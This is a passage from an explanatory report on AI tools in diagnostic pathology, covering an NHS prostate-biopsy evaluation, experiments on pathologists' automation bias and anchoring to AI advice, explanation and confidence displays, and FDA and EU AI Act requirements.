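The second read changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%). Two were changes of diagnosis and 19 were changes of Grade Group, 12 of them upwards and seven downwards. Panels of pathologists, urologists and oncologists judged that five changes (1.3%) could have affected treatment:

- A cancer went from group 3 to group 2, which made active surveillance (regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer progresses) an option. The patient chose treatment anyway.
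- A cancer went from group 3 to group 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting.
- A cancer went from group 2 to group 3, so doctors did not offer surveillance. The patient had his prostate removed.
- A benign diagnosis became a group 1 cancer, and the patient went onto active surveillance.
- A benign diagnosis became ASAP, so doctors would repeat the biopsy sooner if the patient's blood test worsened.

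Nobody has followed these patients for long enough to know whether the new grades were right or the new options better.

The paper lists the grades given by the first pathologist, the software and the reviewing pathologist for each case, so readers can see which grade prevailed.

| Final Grade Group, compared with the software's | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same as the software's | 9 |
| Moved towards the software's but stopped short | 4 |
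| Moved past the software's | 3 |
| Moved in the opposite direction | 2 |
| Changed although the software had agreed with the first pathologist | 1 |

The final grade matched the reviewing pathologist's in 18 of the 19 cases and the software's in about half. For example, the first pathologist put one patient's cancer in group 2, the software put it in group 5 and the reviewer put it in group 3, and the final grade was group 3. In another case, the first pathologist chose group 3, the software group 4 and the reviewer group 2, and the final grade was group 2.

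So part of the 5.4% comes from having another person review the case. Pathologists often disagree about Gleason grades, and the 158 reviews (142 required and 16 requested by pathologists) would probably have changed some grades even if the cases had been picked at random. Part of the software's role was to choose which cases were reviewed. It may have chosen well, but the study didn't test this by also sending a random sample for review. The reviewers also knew both earlier opinions, as they would in normal practice, so the software could have influenced them even where they disagreed with it.

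The review changed the report in only 13% of those 158 cases. On malignant cases, the software and the unassisted pathologist chose the same Grade Group 64% of the time at site A and 51% at site B. The researchers consider this similar to the agreement between pathologists. But all the readers in this study were prostate specialists, and the level of agreement looks more like that between general pathologists (a kappa of 0.4 to 0.5 in earlier work) than between specialists (0.6 to 0.7).

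### A pathologist who knew the AI was coming

The diagnosis that changed from benign to group 1 cancer involved a tiny area that the pathologist had already seen before the software read the slide. The pathologist thought the area was probably benign but was considering an extra stain to make sure. The pathologist knew the software would read the slide next and expected it to mark the area as suspicious, so recorded the case as benign. The software did mark the area, the extra stain was done, and the final diagnosis was cancer.

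The pathologist might well have ordered the stain without the software, even though on paper this is a cancer that the pathologist missed and the AI caught. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against treating such cases as a contest between human and machine.

This affects how to read the 5.4%, because a pathologist who knows that help is coming may be less careful, as here, or more careful to avoid looking wrong afterwards. Nobody knows how many of the other changes came about in a similar way. If the software had missed the area in this case, the benign diagnosis might have stood, with no stain to correct it.

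### Fewer stains at all three hospitals

In the concurrent read, pathologists ordered extra stains for fewer cases than they had without AI.

| Site | Cases stained without AI | Cases stained with AI | Fewer per 100 cases | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 of 303 (38.9%) | 81 of 336 (24.1%) | 15 | 0.50 |
| B | 35 of 136 (25.7%) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 12 | 0.43 |
| C | 50 of 125 (40.0%) | 23 of 111 (20.7%) | 19 | 0.33 |

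An odds ratio compares odds, which here are the number of cases with stains divided by the number without. At site A the odds were 118 to 185 (0.64) before the AI and 81 to 255 (0.32) with it, so the odds ratio is 0.50. The share of cases stained fell by 38% at site A, 46% at site B and 48% at site C. These are large reductions, but smaller than the reductions in the odds. The published ratios also adjust for the mix of diagnoses, so dividing the raw odds for sites B and C gives slightly different numbers.

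All three reductions are statistically significant. But the study compared earlier patients with later ones and didn't randomise, so anything else that changed over the two years could have contributed. For example, the share of patients' MRI scans with the highest suspicion score rose from 41% to 50% at site A, from 18% to 25% at site B and from 19% to 29% at site C. Tumours that are obvious on a scan are probably easier to diagnose without a stain, and the adjustment didn't cover scan results.

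That shift is too small to explain the whole reduction. Even if patients with the highest score never needed a stain, the shift would account for about 40% of the drop at site A and a quarter or less at the other two. The AI probably caused a good part of the reduction. The CONFIDENT-P result supports this, as does *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, which the ARTICULATE PRO team cite for a similar reduction with the same software.

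It is harder to tell whether the skipped stains were unnecessary, as the paper's abstract describes them. Unlike CONFIDENT-B, the study had no routine extra stain that could reveal a cancer missed during the concurrent read. If the software wrongly reassured a pathologist about a cancerous area, the skipped stain would have counted as one saved.

### Thirty hours at one hospital

At site A, the average time from the laboratory receiving a biopsy to the signed report fell from 163 hours to 131. After adjustment for diagnosis, the reduction was 30.1 hours, and all four pathologists there became faster. Site C's reports came 28.9 hours sooner, but it had fewer cases and much more variation, so the difference could be due to chance. Two of its four pathologists in the AI phase also hadn't taken part in the earlier phase. At site B, reports took 6.4 hours longer, which could also be due to chance.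 A colleague there checks every case in time for the meeting where doctors plan treatment, so the reporting time depends on the meeting date.

These hours are time spent waiting rather than working. At site A, about 25 of the 30 hours came from the stage when the case was with the pathologist, so the change wasn't simply due to faster slide preparation in the laboratory.

Fewer stains can't explain most of the gain. To account for the whole 30-hour average, each of the 15 stains avoided per 100 cases would have had to save about 200 hours, longer than the average case took from start to finish. Pathologists may have read faster or hesitated less, or site A may have had a smaller backlog by the end. Site A was also the only hospital where pathologists could open the software directly from the laboratory's records system, which may have helped.

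The researchers suggest that cutting a day from every report could save NHS patients 100,000 days of waiting. That assumes every hospital would do as well as site A, the only one of the three to show a clear reduction. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* more cautiously mentions quicker reports "in some centres". CLP omits that qualification in its report on a press release from Tempus, which now owns Paige. The researchers expect larger gains in accuracy at hospitals without prostate specialists, which is plausible, but those hospitals may also have less of the digital equipment that site A had.

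### What the pathologists thought

Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the final survey. All eight felt confident using the software and would use it if it were available, seven of them for every case. They ranked it most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it marked nothing suspicious. At least two of the hospitals have since adopted it for routine use.

They were less sure about the grading. Five found the Gleason output easy to interpret and two didn't. Three worried that it might influence their own grading, three didn't, and two were neutral.

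Only one of the eight pathologists agreed that AI might reduce requests for extra stains, although requests had fallen at all three hospitals. Either the pathologists didn't notice that their habits had changed, or something other than the software caused more of the drop than the figures suggest. Six thought AI could save time, but impressions like these can mislead, as they did with xPath.

As the researchers acknowledge, these pathologists were experienced specialists with an interest in AI. General pathologists who had the software imposed on them might be less enthusiastic. *Everyday diagnostic work in the histopathology lab*, an observational study of pathologists preparing for such software, finds that accountability and trust are central to whether they adopt it.

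### A reference diagnosis that already included the AI

The researchers measured the software's own accuracy by comparing its output with the final signed diagnosis. But pathologists could see that output before they signed, so if both missed a cancer, the study counted the software as correct. An independent panel would have been a better judge, but the researchers decided that it would delay patients' reports.

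This choice may have affected the results. The software disagreed with the final diagnosis about whether a case was benign in 33 of 386 cases (8.5%) in the second-read phase and 19 of 604 (3.1%) in the concurrent-read phase. The software was the same in both phases, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers note that the second-read phase had few benign cases, and they suspect that pathologists overthought their diagnoses when they knew the software would check them. At site A, pathologists reported ASAP in 9.2% of second-read cases, compared with 6.0% without AI and 3.9% in the concurrent read. Another possible explanation is that pathologists who see the output while still deciding tend to move towards it. In that case, the concurrent-read figures, including a sensitivity of 99% to 100% at sites A and B, would overstate how much the software helps. The study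 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Across the two phases, the software marked nothing suspicious in two of the 744 cases with a final diagnosis of cancer and 15 of the 55 with a final diagnosis of ASAP (27%). It also missed four of ten ASAP slides in Raciti and colleagues' study, so it seems to be consistently weak on ASAP. Pathologists often disagree about ASAP, and some of these cases may have been harmless.

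The count of two missed cancers favours the software because it is per patient. If a patient had cancer on three slides and the software marked only one of them, the study counted that as a success. This is reasonable for judging whether the patient gets a cancer diagnosis, but the software could have missed the slide with the most aggressive tumour.

The software's misses matter most in the second read, the function pathologists valued most. There, 11 of the 54 cases in which the software marked nothing (about one in five) had ASAP or cancer. A "not suspicious" result is therefore good evidence against cancer but weaker evidence that the patient needs no follow-up. This weakness is also a problem for proposals to let software clear benign slides without a pathologist reading them.

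The University of Oxford's announcement says the study shows that AI can be deployed "safely". The main evidence is that the proportions of benign, ASAP and cancer diagnoses didn't change significantly between the phases without AI and with the concurrent read. That would rule out a large shift in the proportions, but they would also stay the same if AI led pathologists to find five extra cancers and miss five others. ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), the study's entry in a public register, goes further, saying there are "no risks to patients" because experts make all the decisions. But the published paper warns that pathologists who rely too much on the software could miss cancers.

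The team registered the study in August 2022, after data collection had started. The register entry lists tumour length and the number of affected biopsies among the main outcomes, but the main paper reports no changes to either.

An NHS award for AI funded the study, and Paige was its industrial partner. According to the disclosures in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, two of the 34 authors worked for Paige. One of them helped design the study and obtain the funding, and both helped write the paper. Paige took no part in the statistical analysis, which is reassuring about the numbers but less so about what the study measured and what the paper emphasised.

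The researchers advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide to avoid missing lesions. Any time saved must therefore come from ordering fewer stains and hesitating less over doubtful areas.

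## Over-reliance: what pathologists do with wrong advice

In the liver study, wrong advice cut the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter, but the odds don't show how the advice misled them. A pathologist may have dropped a correct diagnosis because the software contradicted it, moved partway towards the software's answer, or become surer of a mistake the software also made. A group at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany has measured all three effects in one experiment.

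### The same images, alone and with AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Pathologists routinely make this estimate before genetic testing, because a test needs enough tumour DNA to find a mutation. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 40% for a sample that has 15%, the test may miss the mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary a lot.

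Most participants were qualified pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with AI. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
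|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Average error was about 2.4 points lower with the AI, a statistically significant difference. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the round with AI always came second.

### Giving up a correct answer

Rosbach and colleagues defined automation bias narrowly, as cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong with the AI, when the AI was also wrong. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. For example, if 20% of the cells in an image were tumour cells, an expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 45% and then answered 30% would count as a case. Such cases made up 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%.

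In another 29 estimates, the AI was right and the expert crossed the threshold to agree with it. Switching sides to agree with the AI was therefore wrong slightly more often than right, even though the average error fell. The average error doesn't measure whether an estimate is on the correct side of the threshold.

The 7% also understates how readily the experts gave up correct answers. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those in which the expert could not have been misled out of a correct answer because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If, for illustration, the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, and the experts alone had been right in 100 of the 140 estimates for those images, they would have given up a correct answer 38% of the time. Rosbach and colleagues note that their figure falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review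 found in other medical specialties. But the 7% depends on how often the software is wrong, so it can't be applied to a different tool.

However, the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Someone who estimates 24% one week and 27% two weeks later crosses the cutoff without any advice. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

### Anchoring

Most of the influence was less dramatic than a change of verdict. Anchoring is the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their own answer towards it. A simple formula describes it:

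final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI advice

The weight *w* is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if the expert adopts it completely. For example, if an expert first estimates 30%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the expert settles on 40%, the expert has moved 10 of the 30 points towards the AI's estimate, so *w* is 1/3. The formula gives 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 60 = 40.

When Rosbach and colleagues fitted a similar equation to all 560 estimates, the AI's advice had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. With a *w* of 0.44, the expert in the example would have answered about 43%.

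Moving towards advice is often sensible. If two advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best answer is the average of their estimates. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But the experts couldn't ignore bad advice completely. When the AI was further from the truth than their own first estimate, its influence was weaker but still statistically significant. If the true figure in the example is 30%, moving to 40% turns a correct estimate into a 10-point error.

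The weight of 0.44 is probably somewhat too high. An expert who misjudges an image at first may get closer to the truth on a second look. Because the AI's figure is often close to the truth too, the expert's new estimate would then seem influenced by the AI even if the expert had ignored it.

The countdown raised the weight of the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias occurred 19 times both with and without the countdown. The average error in those instances was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few instances the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown also only partly reproduces a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from a backlog of unread cases.

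More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, the fitted value was about 0.18 lower for participants with over 15 years' experience than for those with under five, though only two participants were in the under-five group. Participants who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less.

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most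 experienced. The numbers don't transfer to pathology, because the experiment was in radiology and the researchers made up the suggestions. But most of Rosbach and colleagues' experts were veterans, so less experienced pathologists may over-rely on AI more than they did.

### When the software makes the same mistake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for it in estimates that were more than five points off. They compared cases in which the AI's estimate was close to the expert's mistaken first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, with cases in which the two were more than 15 points apart. The task, images and make-up of the group match the 2026 paper, so this is almost certainly a different analysis of the same experiment and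 not independent confirmation.

| | Weight of own estimate | Weight of AI advice | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI close to the expert's error (78 estimates) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| AI far from the expert's estimate (139 estimates) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when it agreed with them, and felt more confident in answers that were wrong. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the expert estimates 30% and the AI's figure is 35%. Both estimates are above the 25% threshold, so the expert has little reason to look again.

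The weights are less certain than the table suggests. The researchers included a "close" case only if the final answer was also wrong in the AI's direction, which builds in some agreement with the AI. The separate influence of two nearly equal numbers is also hard to measure. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret. It is reasonable in itself, since an answer is usually more likely to be right when a second opinion agrees. But the added confidence does harm when the software and the pathologist find the same tissue difficult. The liver study suggests this is common, since its model was also worst on the tumours that pathologists found hardest.

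The second read can miss mistakes that the pathologist and the software share. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, pathologists had to order a stain or ask a colleague only if the software disagreed with them, so they did not have to check an error that the software also made.

### A plausible picture

Explanations can reinforce a mistake in the same way. Theodore Evans and colleagues studied how people in digital pathology interpret different kinds of explanation in *The explainability paradox* (2022). Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, a review that Evans co-wrote, draw on that work and warn that an ambiguous explanation can feed confirmation bias. They describe five kinds, using software that counts cells stained for Ki-67, the marker of dividing cells:

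- **Saliency maps** colour the pixels that mattered most.
- **Concept scores** rate how much named features, such as colour or the shape of the nuclei, contributed.
- **Prototypes** are typical examples of each class, such as a typical positive cell.
- **Counterfactuals** are similar images that would have produced a different result.
- **Trust scores** mark where the model is uncertain.

Counterfactuals and trust scores can direct the pathologist to places where the software might be wrong, whereas prototypes are more likely to reassure. The software in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment displayed the tumour cell and the normal cell that it had classified with the most confidence. Those are its easiest cells, so they would usually look right even if it had misclassified many others in the image. The software could also mark every detected cell with a coloured dot. The dots were a much better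 check because the percentage came directly from them, but few people could inspect them all in ten seconds.

Different saliency methods can produce different maps for the same image, and a pathologist usually can't tell which method made the one on the screen. *Decoding pathology*, a review of AI in research and diagnosis, notes that when software predicts mutations, the pathologist often has nothing to compare the red areas with, because many mutations have no known appearance under the microscope. For ordinary diagnoses the pathologist does have an expectation, and a map that matches it may seem to prove the model right. That also weakens SpIntellx's promise that users will know when not to trust its tool.

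Plass and colleagues recommend interfaces that show evidence on request and let the pathologist correct the software, as xPath does, but that also answer "what if" questions.

### Advice with and without an explanation

Few experiments in pathology isolate the effect of an explanation. *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. In its online survey, 116 pathologists and students graded 12 prostate biopsies without AI, with AI advice, or with AI advice plus information about the algorithm's accuracy and how it reached decisions. Accuracy was 87% without AI and 92% with it, and the extra information made no significant difference.

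That information described the algorithm in general and didn't explain its output for a particular biopsy, so the experiment didn't test a heatmap or a "Why?" panel. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, pointed out that the researchers recruited people through an open Facebook group and didn't check their credentials.

Dermatology offers a better test. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI advice alone and with advice plus an explanation. Balanced accuracy averaged 79.9% with advice alone and 82.7% with the explanation. The gain was statistically significant but small. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. They were judging photographs of single lesions, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help pathologists search a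 whole slide.

A smaller ultrasound experiment had a similar pattern. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus. The AI's prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but that further reduction could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

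Neither result shows what an explanation does when the advice is wrong, which matters most for over-reliance. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) comes closer. In that study, written explanations led 85 doctors and other health workers to rely too much on the AI when reading chest X-rays. That is a concern for pathology agents that write out their reasons.

Doctors' opinions of AI explanations are a poor guide to how those explanations affect their decisions. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that AI should explain its diagnoses, but half of them trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep scoring, cites a radiography experiment in which the type of explanation changed how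 far radiologists accepted the AI's advice, and they mostly didn't notice.

The Pathologist, a trade magazine, nevertheless puts explainability first among its five suggestions for avoiding automation bias, citing attention maps as an example. The evidence doesn't support that ranking, especially for attention maps, which often fail to show what drove the result. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology was more cautious. It classed good performance and sound reference diagnoses as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*.

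### Showing the software's doubts

A remedy aimed more directly at the user's judgment is to show how sure the software is. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight French pathologists read 115 slides of larynx biopsies with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The software displayed a diagnosis, a heatmap and a confidence score, labelled high or low. The score measures the gap between the probabilities the model gives its two most likely diagnoses. If it gives 50% to high-grade dysplasia (a precancerous change) and 40% to cancer, the gap is only 10 points.

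Cancer was present in 312 of the readings. The pathologists missed it in about 54 of these without AI and in 35 with AI, so the tool helped overall. The model was also wrong in 19 of the 35 misses, all on the same six slides. It had given all six a low confidence score, so a warning appeared in each of the 19 readings.

The warning often didn't work. In five of those readings, the pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI. A recently qualified pathologist and a non-specialist followed the model and diagnosed low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. The specialists also missed cancers on these slides, but they tended to diagnose high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous error.

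In 15 other missed readings, the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia even though the model had correctly identified the cancer, 12 times with high confidence. Trusting the model too little therefore led to about as many missed cancers as sharing its mistakes. When the model mistook three precancerous lesions for cancer, the pathologists corrected all three.

The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence results, but they did not test it. It would be harder to overlook than a number, but if it appeared on many slides, users would probably learn to click it away.

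Explaining why the software is uncertain may help more than showing an uncertainty score alone. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who could see the model's uncertainty scores while classifying images of blood cells still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. When the researchers added the reasons for the uncertainty, the experts' confidence generally rose for correct predictions and fell for wrong ones, although one of the three groups of questions gave mixed results. Five people and nine questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

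### Training and a first opinion

The French pathologists had a video tutorial and a written guide before they started, but the researchers concluded that this was not enough for the less experienced ones. Similarly, Meyer and colleagues found that telling people how accurate the algorithm was didn't change how they used it.

General instruction may be less useful than training on particular kinds of slides. Most of the six slides in the larynx study had specific problems, such as tissue cut at a slant, crushed tissue, or cancer growing beneath a normal-looking surface. A hospital could teach its pathologists to distrust the software on slides with these problems, but nobody has yet measured whether that works. The French researchers decided against retesting their group because the pathologists might have remembered the slides they got wrong. They recommend following trainees over several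 years instead.

The last remedy is to make pathologists commit to an opinion before they see the software's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal that radiologists first read without AI, record that reading, and learn from cases where they and the AI disagreed. The best evidence for making people think first comes from outside pathology. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people often followed an AI's wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to deliberate.

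Experiments in pathology have not yet tested whether a second read or a concurrent read leads to fewer errors when the software is wrong. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, but they couldn't see those estimates when the AI's figure appeared, so they had no fixed opinion to defend.

Locking in the first diagnosis, as the English hospitals did, takes extra time but would let a laboratory measure its own over-reliance. Once a later stain or a review panel has settled the cases, the laboratory could take those in which the pathologist was right at first and the software was wrong, and calculate how often the pathologist switched to the software's answer. Rosbach and colleagues calculated their 7% with a different denominator.

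## Rules on responsibility: the US authorisation of Paige Prostate and the EU AI Act

On 21 September 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, an earlier version of the software that the English hospitals tried. The FDA called it the first AI software designed to point to the area of a prostate biopsy most likely to contain cancer. Under the authorisation, pathologists must finish reading the slide before they open the software's output.

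### What the FDA authorised

Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which describes the permitted workflow:

1. The software analyses the scan in the background.
2. The pathologist reviews the whole slide and decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which means that the case needs a stain, a deeper slice or a colleague's opinion.
3. The pathologist activates the software, which marks its most suspicious spot, if it has found one.
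4. If the software has marked a spot and the pathologist hasn't diagnosed cancer, the pathologist looks at the slide again, starting with that spot.

The authorisation covers one scanner model and one slide viewer. It excludes grading tumours, measuring them, and using the output as the primary diagnosis. These limits would have ruled out the English hospitals' coloured Gleason patterns and the concurrent read that reduced their staining, so a US laboratory that follows the label can't count on the same reduction.

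The FDA also authorised a fixed version of the software that doesn't learn from new cases. SpIntellx's idea of retraining HistoMapr on pathologists' daily responses would not fit those terms.

### The evidence behind the decision

The agency first looked at the software alone, on 728 slides. It counted a cancer slide as detected only if the software both classified it as suspicious and put the mark on or near the cancer. The software detected 294 of the 311 cancer slides (94.5%). Of the other 17, it classified nine as benign and marked the wrong place on eight. If location hadn't counted, its sensitivity would have been 97.1%.

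This is the closest the FDA came to testing an explanation, and it tested only the location of the mark, not its faithfulness.

The software raised false alarms on 8.1% of benign slides from outside laboratories and 3.3% of those from the hospital where Paige developed it. Innolitics lists blurred scans and pen marks among the causes. Rescanning a slide could also change the result. When researchers scanned 36 benign slides on three scanners, the software wrongly flagged six of them at least once, although it correctly flagged all 35 cancer slides every time.

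The second test was the reader study by Raciti and colleagues. The FDA kept only one slide per patient, which left 527 slides. On these, the 16 pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, and specificity barely changed.

Sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely between readers. Two general pathologists, who missed about a quarter of the cancers without the software, gained 24.0 and 19.3 points. The other 14 readers gained 5.3 points on average, and the two prostate specialists among them gained 0.6 and 5.3. Sensitivity ranged from 73.1% to 96.5% without the software and from 93.6% to 99.4% with it. The software therefore mainly helped the weakest readers reach the level of the others.

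The agency expected the gain for patients to be "substantially lower" than 7.3%, because most patients have a dozen or so biopsies and cancer often appears in several. If a patient has cancer on one slide, the software raises the pathologist's chance of finding it from 89.5% to 96.8%. If the cancer is on two slides, and the pathologist's errors on them are independent, the chance of finding it on at least one rises from roughly 98.9% to 99.9%, a gain of one percentage point. The study had also included extra slides with very small tumours, and the readers couldn't order stains, which would have caught some of the cancers in normal practice.

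An FDA official said in the agency's announcement that Paige Prostate could "ultimately save lives". That is possible, but the study didn't measure the software's effect on patients' final diagnoses, as the FDA acknowledges in the same announcement.

### What later tools must prove

The decision summary lists two risks to health, false negatives and false positives, and does not list over-reliance separately. The agency relied on testing, labelling and the pathologist's judgment to control both risks. The pathologist is therefore one of the safety measures, but the experiments on over-reliance suggest that pathologists are a less effective safeguard when the software is wrong.

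The authorisation also created a new category of device, with requirements called special controls that every later product in the category must meet. They appear in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (2026), from the online edition of US federal regulations. The maker has to:

- test whether the software marks the right regions, including on difficult cases
- test whether its results stay the same across scanners, operators and sites
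- run a study in which the intended users read slides with and without the software
- report results for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different backgrounds and users with different levels of experience
- state on the label that the software is an aid, that users must still evaluate the slide fully, and where the software may fail

None of these controls requires the software to explain an individual result. The regulation mentions heatmaps only as an example of an output that the maker must test. A maker could meet the requirement by showing that the red areas fall on cancer, without showing that they match what the model used. The label must also describe the algorithm, but in Meyer and colleagues' survey, general information of this kind made no difference to pathologists' accuracy.

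I think the FDA was right to put performance first, because a reader study measures whether pathologists make fewer mistakes, while an explanation can be persuasive but wrong. Subgroup results can also reveal bias if the subgroups are large enough. In the Paige study, only 14 of the 171 cancer slides came from Black patients, so one extra miss would have lowered a reader's sensitivity in that group by about seven percentage points.

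### A short list of authorised tools

The new category made clearance easier for competitors, who could now apply by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to Paige Prostate. The FDA (2025) cleared the first such product, Ibex's Galen Second Read, less than nine months after receiving the application. Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* describes software that checks prostate biopsies first diagnosed as benign, flags those that may contain cancer and shows a heatmap.

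Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts 51 authorised AI devices in pathology and related laboratory fields up to 28 April 2026. Most analyse blood or genes. Only seven analyse whole-slide images of tissue, and four of those are stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. The table lists the other three, along with a tool for cervical smears and two later clearances.

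| Tool | US decision | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | Marks the most suspicious spot on a prostate biopsy |
| Genius Cervical AI | January 2024 | Helps staff interpret cervical smears |
| Galen Second Read | January 2025 | Flags prostate biopsies first diagnosed as benign |
| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | Predicts whether a patient will benefit from hormone treatment |
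| ArteraAI Breast | After April 2026 | Estimates the outlook for a patient with breast cancer |
| Aperio iQC DX | By August 2026 | Finds faults in scans, such as air bubbles and blur |

The entry for ArteraAI Breast comes from the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports the clearance of Aperio iQC DX, Leica's quality-control software. The FDA has a separate category for software that finds faults in scans, and this software's output is not for diagnosis.

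Two of the six tools in the table look for cancer in tissue. Both read prostate biopsies and are used after the pathologist's first diagnosis. None of the six detects cancer in the liver, stomach or lymph nodes, which many of the reader studies covered.

More products are available in Europe than in the US. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* discusses at least nine with a CE mark, which a diagnostic product needs for sale in the European Union. But the review also cites criticism that European approvals are opaque and that makers poorly document how they trained and tested their products. US hospitals can find out more about the tools available to them, because the FDA published results for each of the 16 Paige readers.

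The list doesn't cover everything a US laboratory may use, because laboratories can develop AI for their own use without FDA authorisation. A court struck down the agency's attempt to take more control over laboratory-developed tests. A hospital that uses software it developed is both the user and the maker.

### The EU AI Act: high-risk, but no right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, in addition to the existing rules for medical devices. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is on a list of regulated goods and that an outside body must check before sale. The list includes diagnostic tests. EU rules put software for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second-highest of four classes, which requires an outside check. A tool that detects cancer on slides is therefore high-risk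 even when a pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, known risks and limitations. They must also describe its ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore goes further than the FDA's controls, but it does not clearly require a reason for every result, so a crosshair with good instructions might be enough to comply.

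Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term that appears in the Act but not in the FDA's summary.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, however. In the larynx study, some pathologists followed the software's mistakes despite training and low-confidence warnings. A maker that adds a sentence about automation bias to its manual may satisfy an inspector without preventing many errors. A reader study that counts how often pathologists give up correct diagnoses to follow the software would be better evidence of effective oversight.

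Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital must also follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This matters for liability because having a pathologist sign the report isn't enough to meet these duties.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not give patients a right to learn how cancer-detection software influenced their diagnosis. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Cancer-detection software is high-risk for a different reason, because it is a medical product. EU data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means, but this would not normally cover a diagnosis that a pathologist has properly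 reviewed. Patients can still ask their doctor to explain the diagnosis.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Tools already on the market by the applicable date generally come under the rules only if their makers significantly change the design.

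### Who answers for a missed cancer

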